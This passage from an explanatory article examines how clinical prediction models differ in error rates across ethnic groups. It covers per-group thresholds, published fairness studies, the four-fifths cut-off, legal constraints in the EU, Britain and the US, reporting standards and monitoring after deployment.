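The improvements often did not carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the models on five other data sets combined. Models with a high AUROC in Boston also had a high AUROC in the new data, but for 5 of the 16 combinations of finding and attribute, the models with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps in the new data. For 3 more, the relationship was only weakly positive. In a separate example, a model trained in California missed disease at almost the same rate in women and men there. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8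 for men.

On average, the models that stayed fairest in new hospitals were those whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' groups. This supports adversarial training, which aims to remove that information. The evidence for race is more limited because only one of the five external data sets recorded it. None of the methods used a separate threshold for each group, so the study does not show whether that much simpler approach would have worked as well.

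### A separate threshold for each group

When the model ranks patients equally well in every group but gives one group lower scores, separate thresholds can correct the difference without retraining:

1. Take patients whom the developer did not use for training and whose labels are reliable. Calculate each group's FNR and FPR at every possible threshold.
2. Choose a clinical target, such as an FNR of 0.20.
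3. In each group, find the threshold that meets the target.
4. Check the resulting rates, with their confidence intervals, in a new set of patients.

In the worked example, if the scores of White and Black patients are normally distributed, the AUROC is the same in both groups and Black patients' scores are 0.44 standard deviations higher. Raising the threshold for Black patients by 0.44 standard deviations therefore gives them exactly the same error rates as White patients, which is the ideal result. For South Asian patients, lowering the threshold by 0.32 standard deviations equalises the FNR and almost equalises the FPR.

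| Group | FNR before | FNR after | FPR before | FPR after | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 160, unchanged | 720, unchanged |
| South Asian | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 36, then 24 | 44, then 81 |
| Black | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 12, then 24 | 136, then 68 |

Across these three groups, the FNR range falls from 0.20 to zero and the FPR range from 0.15 to 0.01. The classifier still misses 208 patients in total, because it detects 12 more South Asian patients but 12 fewer Black patients.

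If doctors consider a missed case as bad as nine false alarms, only the South Asian threshold is worth changing. Lowering it would find 12 more cases, which would justify up to 108 extra false alarms, and would add 37. Raising the threshold for Black patients to match the White error rates would reduce their net benefit. With only the South Asian threshold changed, the FNR range would be 0.10 and 196 patients would be missed instead of 208. The "Mixed or other" group has too few cases to set a separate threshold for it.

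### When the ROC curves differ

Separate thresholds cannot equalise both the false negative rate and the false positive rate if the model ranks patients better in one group. Plotting sensitivity (1 − false negative rate) against false positive rate for every threshold gives a group's ROC curve, and two groups can have the same pair of error rates only where their curves meet. If one curve is above the other throughout, they meet only where the classifier calls everyone positive or everyone negative.

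Groups A and C from the search for causes have curves like this. Group A has an FNR and an FPR of 0.16, while the lowest equal rates that group C can reach are 0.23. Lowering group C's threshold further, to 0.5, would reduce its FNR to 0.16 but raise its FPR to 0.31.

To match the groups exactly, the hospital would have to make the classifier worse for group A. Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equalized odds, showed that randomising some decisions can do this. Suppose the hospital replaces the classifier's call with the toss of a coin for a share $q$ of group A's patients. Half of those calls will be wrong, so both error rates become

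$$(1-q)\times 0.159 + q \times 0.5$$

Group A's false negative rate reaches 0.227, group C's unrounded rate, when $q$ is 0.20. A coin flip would then decide the result for one in five patients in group A. Out of every 1,000 patients in group A who have the condition, the classifier would miss 227 instead of 159, and no one in group C would benefit.

### Whether equal error rates bring more benefit

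Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (2022), asked whether fairness methods leave patients better off. Their models used American insurance records to predict heart attacks, strokes and deaths from coronary disease within ten years. American guidelines recommend using this risk to decide who should start a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The researchers measured net benefit at two thresholds from the guidelines, 7.5% and 20%, and assumed that a statin reduces anyone's risk by 27.5%.

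The researchers expected ordinary training to do best. They reasoned that a doctor should treat when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. If treatment has the same benefits and harms in every group, it becomes worthwhile at the same risk in every group. So if the predicted risks are right in every group, one threshold gives each group its highest net benefit. If they are wrong, the threshold should be adjusted to correct the error. For example, if only 7.5% of a group's patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome, that group's threshold moves from 7.5% to 10%. The researchers called the net benefit at the corrected thresholds calibrated net benefit.

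The first experiment compared one ordinary model for everyone with separate models for each group, models penalised for unequal AUROC or prediction error, and models trained with distributionally robust optimisation. None of the alternatives had a higher calibrated net benefit than the ordinary model in any group defined by race, ethnicity, sex or existing disease. A few had a slightly higher net benefit before the correction for calibration, because their predicted risks happened to be more accurate near the threshold.

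The second experiment penalised violations of equalized odds. A strong penalty equalised the error rates, mainly by giving almost everyone a score close to the average risk. Net benefit fell in every racial and ethnic group. Correcting the thresholds recovered most of the loss, but the error rates then differed between groups at least as much as in the ordinary model.

These results are strong evidence against equalising error rates by default when treatment is available to everyone who qualifies. They apply less clearly in other settings, because the researchers assumed that the labels were equally accurate in every group and that no shortage limited who could get the drug. The researchers also caution that a model can be well calibrated and still predict poorly for one group, in which case the remedy is a better model.

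### Four remedies for a dementia classifier

*Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for neuroimaging dementia pattern classification* (Ho, Charisis and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that uses the volumes of 144 brain regions on an MRI scan to separate people with Alzheimer's-type dementia from healthy people. The main comparison used 142 people with dementia and 142 without from each of three American groups (non-Hispanic White, non-Hispanic African American and Hispanic), matched by age and sex. Even with equal numbers from each group in training, the classifier missed far more African American and Hispanic patients than White ones.

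They tried four remedies. The first removes the correlation between ethnicity and the brain measurements. The second reweights the training patients to resemble the target group, and the third adapts the model to that group using scans without diagnoses. The fourth, RegAlign, is their own. It trains the model to classify the original patients well, with extra emphasis on difficult cases, and to classify a small number of diagnosed patients from the target group well, with extra weight on missed dementia. It also brings the two groups' average predictions closer together, separately for people with and without dementia.

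The table gives averages over 100 random splits into training and test data, with all groups included in the training data. The FPRs and the figures for the White group are derived from the published averages and gaps.

| Percentage | FNR, ordinary | FNR, RegAlign | FPR, ordinary | FPR, RegAlign | Balanced accuracy, ordinary | Balanced accuracy, RegAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.5 | 10.3 | 18.7 | 19.7 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
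| African American | 30.0 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 12.5 | 77.9 | 86.4 |
| Hispanic | 25.9 | 11.1 | 18.8 | 13.3 | 77.7 | 87.8 |
| Range | 18.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 2.8 |

Missed cases fell by half or more in the two minority groups, with almost no loss for White patients. The FPR range grew, partly because false alarms became rarer among African American patients, who already had the fewest, and slightly more common among White patients. Ho and colleagues also report that RegAlign had the best balance of accuracy and fairness in separate groups of patients, including two other research cohorts.

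The comparison with the other remedies is less convincing. RegAlign learned from diagnosed patients in the target group, whereas the third method had only undiagnosed ones, so part of RegAlign's advantage may come from the additional labels. The first method was unlikely to do well because, according to the published formula and setting, the researchers applied only 5% of its correction. Each test set also had only about 28 people with dementia per group, and the 100 splits reused the same 852 people. The very small p values are therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would perform on new patients.

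### The objection that fairness makes the better-served group worse off

Levelling down is a risk in training as well as in choosing a classifier. Petersen and colleagues explain that if the irreducible error is higher in one group, no training method can make that group's predictions as good as the others'. A method can then equalise performance only by making predictions worse for everyone else, as the coin did for group A. They consider this especially undesirable in health care.

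Training can narrow gaps without levelling down. The dementia classifier improved because the worse-served groups caught up, and Yang and colleagues closed some gaps with little loss of AUROC, although they accept that enforcing equalized odds often levels down. Another option is to aim for the best result in the worst-served group instead of equality, so that harming the other groups gains nothing. Distributionally robust optimisation is designed to do this, but in the statin study it did not raise any group's calibrated net benefit.

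A third reply is that if doctors have missed more cases in one group, a model's measured performance in that group may fall while the patients' care improves. This is a good reason to distrust the measurements, but it does not justify a fairness penalty, because the penalty uses the same labels. The statin study recommends finding out how the error arose and evaluating the model against a better label.

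Petersen and colleagues argue for levelling up by collecting more and better data on the groups for which a classifier performs poorly. They believe near-equal performance is possible in most medical applications, but accept that it may require new measurements or changes in clinical practice. This is slow and does not help patients whom a classifier is missing now. Meanwhile, a hospital can adjust thresholds or retrain the classifier, provided it compares every group's error rates before and after to rule out levelling down.

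### Using ethnicity at the point of decision

Reweighting, penalties and adversaries usually require patients' ethnicity only during training, but separate thresholds for each group require it every time the classifier is used. The hospital must then have a reliable record for each patient, a rule for people who belong to more than one group, and a default threshold for those with no recorded ethnicity. A South Asian patient wrongly recorded as White would get the White threshold and be more likely to go undetected. Doctors would also have to explain why two patients with the same score were classified differently. Sometimes thresholds can be based on another variable instead. Separate thresholds for different X-ray views, for example, reduced a racial difference.

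In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. Parsons and colleagues relied on the exception for scientific research and worked only inside the secure system of the Dutch statistics office. That exception does not cover decisions about a patient's care, but Article 9(2)(h) covers diagnosis and treatment under the responsibility of professionals bound by secrecy. Article 22 sets stricter rules for decisions that significantly affect someone and involve no human. Such decisions can use ethnicity only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and only with suitable safeguards.

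The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems process data on ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, if not before. This helps with testing and training, but a hospital that wants to apply a different threshold to each ethnic group still needs a legal basis for using ethnicity in care.

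Discrimination law is another obstacle to setting different thresholds for different ethnic groups. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and for race it provides no general defence of justification. A higher threshold for Black patients would be clearly open to a claim of direct discrimination, because it would deny some of them a follow-up test that a White patient with the same score would get. Section 158 of the Act permits proportionate measures to meet a group's particular needs or overcome a disadvantage, which might support a lower threshold for a group whose illness the classifier often misses.

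In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal funds. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services applied this to tools that support decisions about patient care. It required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour or national origin as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule did not ban such inputs outright, so a hospital that sets thresholds by ethnicity would need evidence that they improve care for the affected patients.

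## Deciding whether a difference is acceptable and reporting it

A hospital that knows the cause of a difference and what can be done about it still has to decide how much difference to accept. Researchers often use a numerical cut-off. Some accept any ratio between two groups' rates from 0.80 to 1.25, and others accept any difference in error rates below 0.1. Neither cut-off comes from evidence about harm to patients.

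### A rule from American hiring

The ratio comes from the four-fifths rule, part of the guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 to detect discrimination in hiring. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an employer generally fails the test if it selects people from any race, sex or ethnic group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. An employer that hired 50% of White applicants and 35% of Black applicants would have a ratio of 0.70 and fail. The upper limit of 1.25 is 1/0.80, the same limit with the groups swapped.

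The agencies meant the rule as a screening test. The guidelines also let them act on smaller differences that are both statistically and practically significant, and disregard larger ones based on a few people.

The rule compares selection rates, not errors. The nearest equivalent for a classifier is the share of patients it calls positive, which should differ between groups if the disease is more common in one of them. Clinical researchers have applied the cut-off to sensitivity, FNR and FPR instead. Software has helped to spread this practice. The R package fairmodels highlights any ratio outside the band, and Ning, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *seeBias*, describe a similar package that marks the band on its charts. However, they caution against treating the band as a definitive sign of disparity, and say there is no clear consensus on when a difference in performance is evidence of bias.

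The rule may not last much longer in employment law. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026. But according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently these.

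### How three studies applied the cut-offs

Ganta, Kia and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, tested a model that predicts which cancer patients will die within 180 days. Mount Sinai, a New York health system, planned to use it to prompt doctors to talk with these patients about their goals for care. Its clinical leaders decided in advance to count ratios between 0.80 and 1.25 as evidence of no racial bias. The researchers compared sensitivity, FPR and the share of patients classified as positive. The error rates below come from their published sensitivities and specificities.

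| Group | Patients | Deaths | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 4,112 | 373 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Black | 8,180 | 1,209 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| White | 22,580 | 2,268 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Other or unknown | 8,301 | 936 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

All six pairs of groups passed on all three measures. Across groups, the FNR varied by only 0.02 and the FPR by only 0.04. Ratios of FNRs would also have passed, so the result does not depend on choosing a lenient measure. The researchers also tried a stricter band of 0.90 to 1.11. Four ratios fell outside it, all because Black patients had more false positives and more positive predictions than White patients or those of other or unknown race.

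The published ratios are easy to misread. The study's table shows a higher FPR for Black patients than for White patients, but the ratio labelled "Black compared with White" is 0.87, so the researchers must have divided the White rate by the Black one. Someone who saw only the ratio would think Black patients had fewer false alarms and blame the wrong group's threshold.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A fair machine learning model to predict flares of systemic lupus erythematosus*, applied the same band to ratios of FNRs. They used the records of 28,433 patients in Florida to predict which people with lupus would have a flare within three months. They compared Black and Hispanic patients with White patients for two algorithms and three sets of inputs, and all 12 ratios fell within the band. The main model's ratios were 0.91 for Black patients and 1.04 for Hispanic patients. The most extreme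 ratios, 0.80 and 1.24, came from models that used only information about patients' neighbourhoods and predicted flares poorly.

The article's main text gives these ratios without each group's FNR, any confidence intervals or the threshold, so readers cannot tell whether a ratio of 1.24 means 1 or 12 extra missed flares per 100. If a model missed at least 80% of flares in every group, the ratio would always stay within the band, because no rate can exceed 100%. The ratios alone are therefore weak evidence that the model is fair.

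*Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used a difference instead. Its models predict which patients in four Oxfordshire hospitals will leave within 24 hours. A group failed if its sensitivity or specificity differed from the overall rate by more than 0.1, which the researchers called an "illustrative threshold". No ethnic group failed, but other groups did, including emergency patients over 80 and people who had already been in hospital for some time.

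This test is weaker than it looks, because two groups on opposite sides of the overall rate can differ by almost 0.2 and both pass. In the worked example, the overall FNR is 0.201. South Asian patients pass with an FNR 0.099 above it, while Black patients fail with an FNR 0.101 below it, so the test would flag the group with the lowest FNR and clear the group with the highest. The Oxfordshire data also provide little evidence about small ethnic groups, because only 1.1% of admissions were of Black patients and 17.6% had no recorded ethnicity.

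### The same errors can pass or fail

In the worked example, whether the difference between White and Black patients is judged acceptable depends heavily on the form of the measure, even though the classifier's predictions are the same in every row.

| Measure | White | Black | Smaller divided by larger | Four-fifths test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 | Pass |
| FNR | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Fail |
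| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 | Pass |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 | Pass |
| Share called positive | 0.17 | 0.305 | 0.56 | Fail |

A developer who wanted the classifier to pass could report sensitivity and specificity, and a critic could report the false negative and false positive rates instead. The difference between groups is the same size either way, but here it is 0.10, right at the cut-off, so the classifications of one or two patients would determine whether the classifier passes.

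Chance also affects the ratio. The sensitivity ratio between South Asian and White patients is 0.875, above the 0.80 cut-off, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.77 to 0.99, so the true ratio could be below 0.80. A hospital that insists on a cut-off should require the whole interval to lie within the acceptable range, as an equivalence test does.

### Counting the difference in patients

A hospital can express the difference as a number of patients and ask clinicians whether they would accept it, instead of borrowing a cut-off. In the worked example, for every 100 patients with the condition in each group, the classifier misses 30 South Asian patients and 10 Black patients. The difference is 20 patients per 100, with a 95% interval of 10 to 30. Clinicians can judge these numbers without knowing what a ratio of 0.78 or 0.33 means.

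Whether a difference is acceptable depends on how the errors affect patients. If the Oxfordshire models miss 10 more discharges per 100 in one group than in another, staff may prepare those patients' medicines and transport late. If a cancer screen misses 10 more cancers per 100, some of those patients may die. It makes no sense to apply the same limit of 0.1 to both.

In the cancer-mortality study, the FPR was 0.32 for Black patients and 0.28 for White patients, so Black patients who survived had roughly 280 more false alarms than they would have had at the White rate. Ganta and colleagues considered this unlikely to do much harm, because a false alarm leads only to a conversation, whereas a missed patient may go without important end-of-life care. They therefore gave priority to equal sensitivity. But they recognised that if false alarms stayed more common in one group, doctors might start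 to ignore the alerts for those patients. The extra false alarms could then cause missed conversations that the FNR does not measure.

Ning and colleagues suggest a similar translation for PPV. 1/PPV is the average number of positive calls needed to find one patient with the condition. In the worked example, this is 1.5 for South Asian patients, 2.1 for White patients and 2.3 for Black patients. A clinic can use these figures to plan follow-up tests, but they don't count missed patients, so they cannot replace the FNR.

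The hospital should choose its limit before seeing the results, as Mount Sinai's leaders did, and record who chose it and why. Patients from the groups concerned should have a say, since they bear the consequences. A difference within the limit can still be worth reducing if doing so would do little harm to the other groups.

### What a report should contain

A good report lets readers who disagree with the hospital's limit apply their own.

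| What to report | In the worked example | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Counts in each group | 36 of 120 South Asian patients with the condition missed; 44 false alarms among the 880 without it | Recalculate any measure, or combine several studies |
| FNR and FPR with intervals | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.39) and 0.05 (0.04 to 0.07) for South Asian patients | See how far chance could explain a difference |
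| The threshold and the reason for it | One threshold for every group, and the number of false alarms that doctors would accept to find one case | Judge whether the threshold suits their own clinic |
| Each range and the groups that produce it | FNR: 0.20, South Asian highest and Black lowest. FPR: 0.15, Black highest and South Asian lowest | See which patients are worse off, and for which error |
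| Missing ethnicity | None here; otherwise the number of patients and the error rates among them | Judge whether the missing patients could change the result |

The counts matter most, because readers can calculate nearly everything else from them. They are useful even for a group too small to analyse. Ganta and colleagues left 42 Native American patients out of their comparisons, but their table shows that nine of them died. A later review could pool these patients with those from other studies if it also had the classifier's predictions.

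Two sets of guidelines cover much of this. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist published in 2024 for studies of clinical prediction models, asks researchers to report performance with confidence intervals, including for key sociodemographic groups. It also asks them to justify any threshold, give the numbers of patients and outcomes, describe how they handled missing data, and state whether they assessed the outcome in the same way in every group. STANDING Together, a set of international recommendations on health data sets, asks those who compile data to explain how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity and which groups are missing or under-represented. It asks developers to identify in advance the groups at risk of worse performance and to report results for each one. Neither defines an acceptable difference or specifically asks for a range, so readers of a study that follows both may still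 have to search a long table for the largest gap.

### How often researchers report results by ethnicity

Most published evaluations omit even the basic figures. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) reviewed 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products. Only 45 studies (8%) gave the racial or ethnic make-up of their patients, and 9 (under 2%) gave the product's performance by race or ethnicity, compared with 67 that gave it by age. Newer studies were no more likely than older ones to report results by race or ethnicity. One author carried out the search, which ended in November 2024, so the review may have missed some studies, but too few to change the conclusion.

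Walston and colleagues also worked out how little an overall figure reveals about a small group. If $S$ is the overall sensitivity and $x$ is the group's share of patients with the condition, the group's sensitivity could be as low as

$$S_{\min} = 1-\frac{1-S}{x}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Asian patients made up about 14% of a typical data set in the review. If the disease was equally common in every group, a product with an overall sensitivity of 0.85 could in principle have missed every Asian patient who had it. The same is true of the worked example, where the classifier's 213 misses could have included all 120 South Asian patients with the condition. Such extreme results are unlikely, but the overall figure cannot rule them out.

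Public documents on approved devices have similar gaps. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised 168 AI devices in 2024, and the summaries for 26 of them (15.5%) reported race or ethnicity, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. An earlier review of 692 devices, cited in *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, found race or ethnicity in only 3.6% of summaries. Reporting may therefore have improved, though the two reviews may not have counted in the same way. Both figures cover only the reporting of who was in the test data. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 91.3% of devices had no reported assessment of bias, and that the reported assessments focused mainly on sex and age. In Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology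 software* found no product with published performance by ethnicity.

Researchers often cannot report differences between ethnic groups because their data do not include ethnicity. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America describes a study of 23 public chest X-ray data sets, of which only 17% reported race or ethnicity. Walston and colleagues suggest that researchers without local ethnicity data also test the product on a benchmark data set that includes ethnicity. This can reveal a difference that the local study would miss, but the benchmark's patients and scanners may differ from the hospital's.

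### What regulators require

Regulatory approval does not show that a product works equally well in every ethnic group. Walston and colleagues point out that FDA authorisation or a European CE mark shows that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, and that manufacturers do not have to publish the evidence in a peer-reviewed journal.

In the United States, the FDA's 2017 guidance on device studies recommends analysing results by race and ethnicity, and its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommends reporting performance for relevant subgroups. Neither document binds manufacturers, but the 2024 rule on discrimination binds hospitals that receive federal funds. A separate federal rule required suppliers of certified health record software to give users information about the validity and fairness of the predictive tools they supply, but in December 2025 the health department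 proposed removing that requirement.

The EU's AI Act treats AI medical devices as high-risk if they need an outside body's certification. Their manufacturers must examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and must monitor the devices after sale. The instructions must state the device's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

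None of these American or European rules sets a numerical limit on the difference in error rates between ethnic groups, so a hospital that cites the four-fifths rule as a legal standard for clinical error rates is mistaken. Ahmed also notes that surgical prediction models still have no standard framework for auditing.

### Measuring again after deployment

Error rates can change after a hospital starts using a classifier, even if nobody changes the model. Wei and colleagues trained their discharge models on data from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on two later periods. For emergency patients, sensitivity fell from 0.62 in 2019–20 to 0.50 in 2021–22, after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the false negative rate rose from 0.38 to 0.50. The FPR stayed at about 0.1. The rise in the false negative rate is larger than the 0.1 difference the researchers had allowed between a group's rate and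 the overall rate. Likely reasons include changes in why people came to hospital and in the support available after they left. The published comparison of ethnic groups covers only the earlier period, so it cannot show whether the decline affected every group equally.

The way researchers build a test set can also make its results differ from a model's performance in practice. For patients who died, Ganta and colleagues used data from the last 30 days of life to distinguish them more clearly from surviving patients. In the clinic, the model has to recognise patients who may still have up to 180 days to live and may not yet look as ill. Its FNR could therefore be higher than the published figure, and the increase could differ between groups. Mount Sinai planned to track disparities on a dashboard once the model was in use.

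The hospital should also compare the groups again before switching to an updated model, because each new version can have different error rates. Wei and colleagues suggest retraining their models two or three times a year. Some manufacturers can update a product without a new application if the FDA has approved a plan for the changes in advance. Of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, 28 had such a plan.

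Error rates become harder to measure once doctors act on a classifier's predictions. Suppose the classifier in the worked example predicts a complication, and treatment prevents it in 40 of the 108 Black patients whom the classifier correctly flagged. The hospital's records would then show 68 true positives and 12 false negatives, so the FNR would appear to rise from 0.10 to 0.15, and the 40 patients who benefited would count as false positives.

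With a diagnostic classifier, the measured FNR usually falls instead, because doctors may test only the patients it classifies as positive. As with chart review before deployment, the hospital has to check a random sample of patients with negative results from each group.

Monitoring also requires enough cases. If the 10,000 patients in the worked example represent one year, about 10 South Asian and 10 Black patients with the condition arrive each month. Even if the true FNR were 0.20 in both groups, their monthly rates would differ by about 0.14 on average through chance alone. A dashboard that raised an alarm at every monthly gap above 0.1 would often raise false alarms, and staff would soon ignore it. Combining the latest 12 months gives a steadier figure. For a serious condition, the hospital can also investigate each missed case when staff discover it, without waiting for the rates to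 differ significantly.
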